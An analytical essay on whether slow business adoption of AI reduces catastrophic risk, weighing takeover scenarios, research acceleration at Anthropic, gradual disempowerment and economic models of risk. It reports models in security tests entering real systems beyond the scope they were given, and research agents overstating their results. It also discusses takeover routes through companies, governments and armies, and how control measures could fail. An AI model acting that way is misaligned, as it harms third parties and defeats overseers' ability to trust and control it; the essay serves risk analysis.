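Models have also caused harm during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which its models got into other organisations' real systems without permission. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, reported a similar problem in August. In 9 of its 43 test runs, the model Mythos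 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses another incident, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe as the first four. But people could be affected without being customers, and slower adoption by businesses wouldn't have protected them.

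### From a faster laboratory to a loss of control

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, made the opposing argument. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they can adopt their newest models immediately. Recursive self-improvement could then make AI far more capable before most firms had finished reorganising around the first generation.

If the system at the end of this process is misaligned and its developers don't realise it, it could first gain influence inside the company, where it already writes the code and helps train its successors. It could then gain influence over officials who ask it for advice, or armed forces that buy the company's products. In a survey Alexander cited in 2025, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also thought a superintelligent system could help its company persuade bureaucracies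 to remove obstacles.

A few people could take power in much the same way, even with a system that had exactly the aims they wanted. If it obeyed only a company's leaders or a handful of officials, they could use it against everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very powerful company could do catastrophic damage with AI, and this is one reason they want to spread control of the technology widely.

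Some of these steps need far more adoption than others.

| Step | Who has to adopt AI | What it needs physically |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses its new model for research | The company | Chips and electricity it already has |
| Research speeds up and abilities rise | The company | Probably more chips and electricity |
| The system, or the few people who command it, gains control of the company | The company | Little beyond its computers |
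| The same system or people gain power over a government or army | A few agencies or commands | Existing weapons and networks |
| The system can manage without human workers | Much of industry | Robots, factories, mines and power stations |

The early steps depend on the rest of the economy because somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Amodei held back Anthropic's spending on computing power partly because he was unsure how quickly customers would pay for AI. If businesses adopt it slowly, AI companies will earn less and may have to slow their research. Investors can cover the difference for a while if they expect large profits later.

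The last step could take much longer, though Alexander expects AI to help industry overcome the barriers. Without robots, an AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. But a system could take control much earlier if people kept the power stations running because they supported it, feared it or didn't know it was giving the orders. So the need for robots is a better reason to expect a delay before extinction than before a loss of control.

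Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern, but they leave it out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Their evidence about cautious hospitals and courts therefore doesn't address the part of the argument about the armed forces.

### Can AI do AI research?

The argument also requires AI to be good at AI research, which involves much more than programming. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that AI research involves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether AI could do a whole project. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique, giving each 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent technique invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

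On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. Accounting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, and the gain the model reported was due to chance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which made a high score by chance more likely, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate. Either way, AI researchers that do this are less useful because people have to check their work.

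Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better, but still fell short of it. They evidently had trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out. But Epoch AI chose a human paper that had succeeded, and many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the main research questions from two then-unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

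AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on over a hundred hours that the researchers spent reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

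Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written the work they were grading. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were among the researchers, acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the study. They recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them. The results also fit METR's November 2026 update on abilities that matter for AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AI was still improving quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

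These tests are good evidence that the AI models of mid-2026 could not replace a company's researchers, but weaker evidence about how much those models could speed the researchers up. Research can go much faster without being fully automated if agents do the engineering and people choose the questions. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk report.

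### The speed-up at Anthropic

By then AI companies were already using AI heavily. Jack Clark wrote in May in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley programmed entirely through AI systems.

But more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to use the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced to estimate how much faster they had become. If they used to spend half their time programming, and every project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant programming could at most double their code output. A larger rise would suggest that AI had sped up their other work too, or that they were writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

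METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure the effect more directly. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, based on an index of test scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

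The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests and falling to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index also mostly covers well-defined tasks, where AI agents can most easily help improve a model's score. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

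Anthropic's statements moved in the same direction. In August it publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI roughly doubling the pace of research.

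Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods:

growth in ability = growth from computing power + growth from better methods

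Suppose each source used to contribute one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four without buying computing power any faster, better methods have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

pace of new methods = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

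Labour has to increase ninefold to triple the pace with the same computing power. Cotra estimates about tenfold, partly because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the effect at about twelvefold.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR had earlier found Anthropic's staff surveys to be poor evidence, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The calculation is also very sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, better methods would have to contribute 1.8 units, and labour would have to increase only about threefold.

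Even a modest acceleration matters if it compounds. Suppose one generation of AI takes ten months to develop. Each generation makes research 20 percent faster, but is 10 percent harder to build than the last. The second generation then takes 9.2 months, and the tenth takes 4.6. If each generation is instead 30 percent harder to build than the last, the tenth takes nearly 21 months. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that both sides of this debate rely on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better data.

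Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Meanwhile, the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose only from 41 to 45 percent between November 2025 and May 2026. An AI company can clearly change faster than the economy around it, and pointing to slow diffusion can't rebut that part of Alexander's argument.

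### Why the risk was low in 2026

Faster research is dangerous only if the resulting systems are hard to control. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on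 Anthropic's internal report.

Automated research would weaken the protection that comes from AI systems' limited ability. If a system is safe because it can't yet do much damage, each improvement makes it less safe unless its developers get better at controlling it or giving it the right aims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

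Competition could make companies less careful. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the first company to automate research could gain a decisive advantage, so companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor think such races are an old problem that regulation can solve, as it did in mining and aviation. They also point out that unsafe self-driving companies lost out to Waymo. But a company's use of AI in its own laboratory is much harder for customers or regulators to judge than car crashes, which the public can see and blame on the company responsible.

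### Bottlenecks and power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster research would lead to an explosion in abilities. A company could run short of computing power or need data that only real experiments can provide. A system can't learn how a new policy affects an economy by reasoning alone, and societies won't let AI companies experiment freely on people. New bottlenecks may also appear once companies remove the current ones. In that case, even a hundredfold speed-up of some research tasks might make the whole process only slightly faster.

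Alexander replied that AI could learn to need less data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, whereas self-driving cars took decades, so people can't be at a fundamental limit on how fast anyone can learn from experience. He also noted that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, which might teach a good enough learner a great deal about people. This data does depend on wide use, but only on the shallow kind that AI already has, which doesn't require firms to reorganise.

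METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. The acceleration is also evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't completely fix the pace of research, because if it did, AI assistance couldn't have sped research up. But a less strict bottleneck could still stop the process well short of superintelligence, and some dangerous skills may need practice in the real world.

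Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that intelligence isn't power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change their environment far more, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They also argue that people who use AI will remain about as capable as AI acting alone, except in a few areas, such as chess, where speed matters a lot.

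Intelligence and power are different. A brilliant system on an isolated computer can't do much, but AI companies want their systems to do research, which requires giving them computing power and access to code. Alexander saw no reason why the limit of ability should lie near the best humans, who have kept improving as their methods and tools improved. People with AI assistance can keep up with a misaligned system only if their assistant is aligned, and another copy of the same model may have the same fault.

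Both groups expect AI's role in research to increase gradually. Alexander objects that gradual growth can still be extremely fast, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski. Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In his 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that he took the possibility seriously but wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it", and that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but a loss of control could happen without mass unemployment coming first.

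### Control without alignment

The two main ways to make a powerful AI system safe are to try to give it the right aims, which is called *alignment*, and to limit the damage it could do with the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on the second. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, checking it before and during use, and building in automatic shut-offs. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and they note that developers can examine a system's inner workings, which gives them an advantage.

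Alexander agreed that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they buy time to find better ones, but he doubted that they would hold against a superintelligent system. He argued that passwords and spam filters work well enough against ordinary criminals, but a spy agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy, however good its computer security is.

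The comparison fits a system that works inside an AI company, since it has an insider's access. It is less helpful for judging how capable a system must be before the controls fail. METR's misalignment review found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than it had seemed, which is some reason for concern even at present levels of ability. The case for relying on control would be much stronger if outside testers had found that the safeguards, rather than the models' limited abilities, were keeping the risk low.

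### Is the risk speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk might be zero, and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They consider the risk of nuclear war different because it depends on events that nobody can foresee.

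Alexander argued against this distinction. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, also affect the chance of nuclear war, and forecasters disagree widely about that chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 percent or more.

The asteroid example is also a poor argument for giving a risk low priority. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that advanced AI poses no risk of catastrophic misalignment, and a 10 percent chance that it poses a 20 percent risk. The overall risk is then 2 percent, the same as the asteroid's, and astronomers responded to that by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority. Alexander read them as recommending that speculative risks be ignored, but they don't explicitly say that.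 They do object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe to set policy, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on.

Alexander's main example was the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were rare and didn't trust extrapolations from the early spread. The growthers were right, and Alexander thought governments should have acted on the best guess available instead of waiting for proof.

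He anticipated the objection that he had picked a case in which the worriers were right, and mentioned the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as one in which they were wrong. A more important difference between the pandemic and AI is that people in March 2020 could count infections and already knew that the virus killed. METR's measurements of faster research are a little like those early case counts because they show something growing, but they don't show whether a much more capable system would turn against its developers. The incidents during security tests and the misleading research reports are some evidence that training doesn't reliably give models the aims their developers want, but they are much less serious than an attempt to take power.

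## Whether slow adoption lowers or raises the danger

Slow adoption can't rule out an attack by people using AI or a loss of control inside an AI company, though it affects how well prepared everyone else is. It protects better against harms that can happen only once people depend on AI for much of what they do.

### Learning from small failures

Slow adoption gives people time to find a system's faults before many lives depend on it. How much this helps depends on how people discover the faults. Suppose hospitals let an AI system set drug doses, and a fault in it damages some patients' kidneys, but nobody can detect the damage for two years. By then the system will have treated 2,000 patients if it treats 1,000 a year, or two million if it treats a million a year.

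Now suppose the fault kills one patient in 10,000 straight away, and doctors notice the pattern after five deaths. Hospitals will have treated about 50,000 patients by then, whether that takes weeks or fifty years. Slow adoption delays both the deaths and the discovery, but about as many people die before doctors notice.

Late adopters can miss the small failures altogether. A firm that first uses AI in 2035 will buy the models of 2035 without having used those of 2026, so its first accidents will involve a much more capable system than the one an early adopter learned on.

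The benefit of waiting is clearer for critical systems, such as power grids and weapons. A faulty or hijacked AI system can do less damage if it advises an engineer than if it runs the power station. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, recommends that AI not control critical systems autonomously but still spread through the economy where it is beneficial.

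### Gradual disempowerment

One proposed route to catastrophe depends on wide adoption at every stage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control over its future without any AI system trying to seize power. Firms, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI because it did them better or more cheaply.

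People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. They also have influence because these systems need them to function, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. Firms need workers and pay them, and what workers buy largely determines what firms produce. Workers have received around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and without a lot of redistribution, ordinary people would have less influence over what the economy produces.

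Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated country to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

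Their argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an ideology going.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice all this, competition makes it hard to stop, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Some remedies also shift the loss of influence from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on the government just as it stops needing them. Meanwhile, people might be getting richer, with less crime and better public services, so the loss of influence could be hard to see. In the worst case, they would end up unable to afford land, energy or food.

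*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes much the same path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't meet their basic needs. Slow adoption would clearly delay this, but whether it would prevent it depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose workers' share of national income is going to fall from 60 to 10 percent. Over ten years, it would fall by 20 points between one American presidential election and the next, and voters would get two or three chances to respond. Over fifty years, it would fall by 4 points between elections, and they would get about twelve.

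Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people would organise against losing their influence, probably with serious social conflict, and that this could slow or reverse the loss. The objection is a good one. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of economic power shaping policy and public opinion for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. Such resistance takes a long time, so it is more likely to succeed if adoption is slow.

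But slow change is also easier to ignore, and a fall of 4 points between elections might not decide many votes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

Some parts of the process also don't need slow institutions to change. A person can start relying on a chatbot's judgement overnight, without any reorganisation at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. The wide but shallow use of AI in 2026 may be enough to start this.

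Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the harder people will try to get around it. Delay caused by old equipment and long approval processes is probably even weaker protection. Nobody chose it to preserve human influence, so nobody will defend it for that reason once a cheaper alternative appears.

### How slow adoption can add to the danger

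Attackers won't wait while a hospital spends two years approving an AI security tool. Organisations take about three months to fix half of the flaws that attackers are exploiting. AI could shorten that time, but only in organisations that use it.

Not all adoption helps defenders, though. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies jointly urged organisations to be careful about adopting AI agents, according to *The Guardians Can’t Keep Up*. An agent with access to a firm's files and email gives attackers one more thing to hijack. An organisation might be safest if it quickly adopts AI to check its software but is slow to let AI run its business.

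Slow adoption may also give the public little warning if AI is improving quickly inside the companies that develop it. People judge a technology largely by what it does around them, so if AI hardly changes their work, they have little reason to demand rules for it. Outsiders also see few of the failures that would show which rules are needed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from research that AI has accelerated. Such reports would replace some of the warning that wide use provides, but they rely on companies to recognise the danger and report it honestly.

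Jedlička gives a reason to doubt that the public would stay calm. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a bank. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the belief that vastly superior AI is coming, whether or not it has arrived. Such fear could lead to rules before an accident does, but those rules could be poorly designed, because people with little experience of a technology know less about where it fails.

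Slow adoption might also concentrate AI's abilities in a few companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, explains that when computing power becomes cheaper and is used more efficiently, more organisations can train a model of any given ability, but the developers with the most computing power can also train a better one than before. These leaders therefore tend to reach new abilities first. If they use their best models immediately while a government department is still approving a two-year-old one, the gap in what the two can do is larger than the gap between their models. Lower revenue from slow customers may hold the leaders back a little, unless investors make up the shortfall.

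### Adding the effects together

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that, if adoption is fast, the next thirty years bring a 2 percent chance of catastrophe through misuse, a 3 percent chance through loss of control at a developer, and a 5 percent chance through wide dependence on AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 9.7 percent

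Slow adoption might reduce the danger from wide dependence to 1 percent, but raise the danger from misuse because defenders are slower too.

| Invented scenario | Misuse | Loss of control at a developer | Wide dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9.7% |
| Slow adoption, defence unaffected | 2% | 3% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Slow adoption, defence somewhat slower | 4% | 3% | 1% | 7.8% |
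| Slow adoption, defence much slower | 6% | 3% | 1% | 9.7% |

In this example, the danger from misuse has to triple before slow adoption stops helping. But that threshold depends on how much danger came from wide dependence. If it was only 0.5 percent, the total under fast adoption is 5.4 percent, and removing wide dependence entirely lowers it to 4.9 percent. A rise in misuse from 2 to 3 percent would outweigh that reduction. So two people who agree about every effect of slow adoption can still disagree about whether it makes us safer, because they disagree about which catastrophe is most likely.

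The assumption of independence matters much less. If no two of the catastrophes could happen together, the total under fast adoption would be 10 percent, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 5 percent. The choice of thirty years may matter more, because some of the fall from 5 to 1 percent could be danger that slow adoption only postpones to the following thirty years.

### Growth against extinction

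Even if slow adoption lowers the risk, it also delays the benefits that might make the risk worth taking. Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, has modelled this trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people run it, but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People choose T to make expected welfare as large as possible:

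expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u is the wellbeing a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption, and death counts as zero.

Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g, and costs a chance δ of losing something worth v. People should therefore keep going until δ × v equals g, or

v = g/δ

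In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. Jones first assumes log utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case v = 6 + gT. Setting this equal to g/δ gives

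T = 1/δ − 6/g

With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all.

Jones says he made up both values of δ, and Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) reports his caution that none of the results are predictions or recommendations. Most people will find it absurd to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, a result that follows largely from assuming log utility, which means a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, and people should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

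Jones doesn't consider slow diffusion, but we can extend his rule to it. Suppose firms absorb AI so slowly that it adds only 2 percent a year to consumption. Only the first row of this table is from Jones.

| Case, with log utility | g | δ | g/δ | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's example | 10% | 1% | 10 | 40 | 33% |
| Slow diffusion, risk unchanged | 2% | 1% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
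| Slow diffusion, risk falls in proportion | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 200 | 33% |
| Slow diffusion, half of the risk falls in proportion | 2% | 0.6% | 3.3 | 0 | 0% |

If the risk comes from the mere existence of powerful AI, slow diffusion removes most of the benefit and none of the danger, and people shouldn't run the AI. If all of the risk comes from wide use, g/δ stays at 10 and the rule is unchanged, so people accept the same total risk for the same total gain, spread over 200 years instead of 40. If the risk comes from both, the rule allows some use only if at least five-sixths of the original risk came from wide use. Slow diffusion can therefore make AI safer but less worth using, because the benefit can shrink proportionally more than the risk.

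In the model, 200 years of use is no worse than 40, because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The difference between the two would matter a great deal to people alive now. In the first 40 years of the 200-year case, consumption would only slightly more than double, though the chance of extinction would also be only about 8 percent.

The most important loss from slow adoption may be delayed medical progress rather than slower growth. In a second version of the model, people decide whether to accept a single risk of extinction in return for permanently faster growth. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1 percent, because consumption can add only so much wellbeing. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit at 10 percent growth would be 29 percent. By the same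 equation, it would still be about 26 percent if AI halved the death rate and added nothing to growth. On these assumptions, years of delay in medicine do far more harm than years of delay in offices, and delay is hardest to avoid in medicine because of clinical trials.

These limits may be too high. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk.

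### Risk without the growth

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel complained about the same bargain in his 2024 article *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that AI had introduced a lasting danger while economic data showed almost no gain. Output per hour in the United States was still below its pre-2020 trend. His explanation was that AI learns best to produce things with plentiful training data, such as internet commentary, but people already produce plenty of these, so more of them isn't worth much.

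Hoel didn't think catastrophe was close. He argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, so creating something equally intelligent is dangerous in the long run, even if the danger takes a century to appear. Accepting that danger in exchange for economic gains looked worse to him the longer the gains took to arrive.

One of his readers objected that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would also have to be good at valuable work, such as programming. The objection is strong if AI brings little growth because it isn't very capable, since it then probably isn't very dangerous yet either, and g and δ are both small. Jones likewise thinks that the AI most likely to make people much richer is also the most likely to threaten their existence. The objection is weaker if AI is capable but firms are slow to use it. A system that is good at programming produces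 value only once people put it to use, but some of the danger exists before then.

Growth was absent in 2024 at least partly because models were weak. By late 2026 AI was far more capable, but most workers still made only shallow use of it, which is closer to the situation Hoel described. To support his complaint, Hoel would still need evidence that the danger has grown, since low growth would be no reason to stop using a safe technology.

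Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a conclusion like Hoel's even though they expect enormous benefits. They consider AI that could do all human work and make the economy grow roughly as fast as computing power, at 20 to 30 percent a year. They find that if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, someone choosing on behalf of humanity would often prefer not to develop such AI, unless wellbeing can rise without limit. Their calculation leaves out accidents and misuse, as well as slow diffusion, which would reduce the benefits. Including any of these would strengthen their case for caution.

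### When damage may be permanent

In Jones's model, people know the risk from the start, so they have nothing to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology when nobody knows whether it will turn out to be disastrous. Each industry can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which it does damage in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries cannot switch back.

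In the simplest case, an industry should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the gain from switching for a year. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the probability that it arrives this year if so, and η is the probability that the industry then can't switch back. The bracketed term is the total value the industry would lose by being stuck forever, where d is the yearly damage as a multiple of its output and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

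Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and an even chance of being stuck. They set g_O at 2 percent and ρ at 4 percent. If g_N is 2.6 percent, an industry that would suffer damage of three times its output faces these choices, with the old technology's output set at 100 throughout:

| | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
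|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a disaster is coming, if none has happened yet | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Gain from a year of the new technology | 0 | 13 | 27 |
| Expected loss from being stuck | 96 | 44 | 19 |
| Should it switch? | No | No | Yes |

Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Industries with little to lose switch first, and the whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

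If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8 percent a year, the economy should take almost 60 years to adopt it, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. In year 40 the same industry would gain 105 from a year's use, but its expected loss would be 172. The result depends heavily on assuming that the damage lasts forever and keeps growing at 3.8 percent, barely below the discount rate. If people could repair the damage within a decade, waiting would be worth much less.

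Firms left to themselves would adopt too quickly in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media company that profits from disinformation that harms democracy. Relying on cautious institutions to slow adoption has the same weakness, because they are slowest where managers fear blame, which isn't always where society has the most to lose.

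Joshua Gans, another economist, disputes the assumption that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that harms show up only through real use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 40 percent chance of also doing damage of 3 a year, and a year of full use reveals whether it does. In the first year, people expect to lose 0.2 (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). If AI turns out to be harmful, they stop using it, and if not, they gain 1 in the second year. That makes the second year worth 0.6 on average and the two years together worth 0.4, so they should try it. If they can't stop, they expect to lose another 0.2 in the second year, or 0.4 in total.

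The hospital examples show that both kinds of learning are realistic. Waiting is better when a fault takes years to appear, while use is better when a fault appears once in 10,000 cases, provided that people can stop using the system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a regulator can require limited trials before deciding whether to release or withdraw a system. That works well for a system that might misjudge drug doses, but a small trial reveals little about what happens when a whole economy depends on AI.

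Acemoglu and Lensman's model also leaves out harm that comes before adoption. In their equations, a disaster does no damage if no industry has adopted the technology. Waiting is therefore safe, and in the meantime the technology keeps improving and society keeps learning. But part of the damage could fall on everyone, as it would if attackers used AI against hospitals that had never bought any. An industry would suffer that part whether or not it adopted AI, so the damage would cancel out of the adoption decision. The model's optimal path would be the same forty-year path, however large that part of the damage was. If adopting AI helped hospitals defend themselves, waiting would also leave them more vulnerable, which the equation doesn't include.

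Acemoglu and Lensman count AI-aided cyberattacks among the harms their model covers, which fits poorly with this assumption. They acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risks or help people learn about them, but leave both possibilities to later work.

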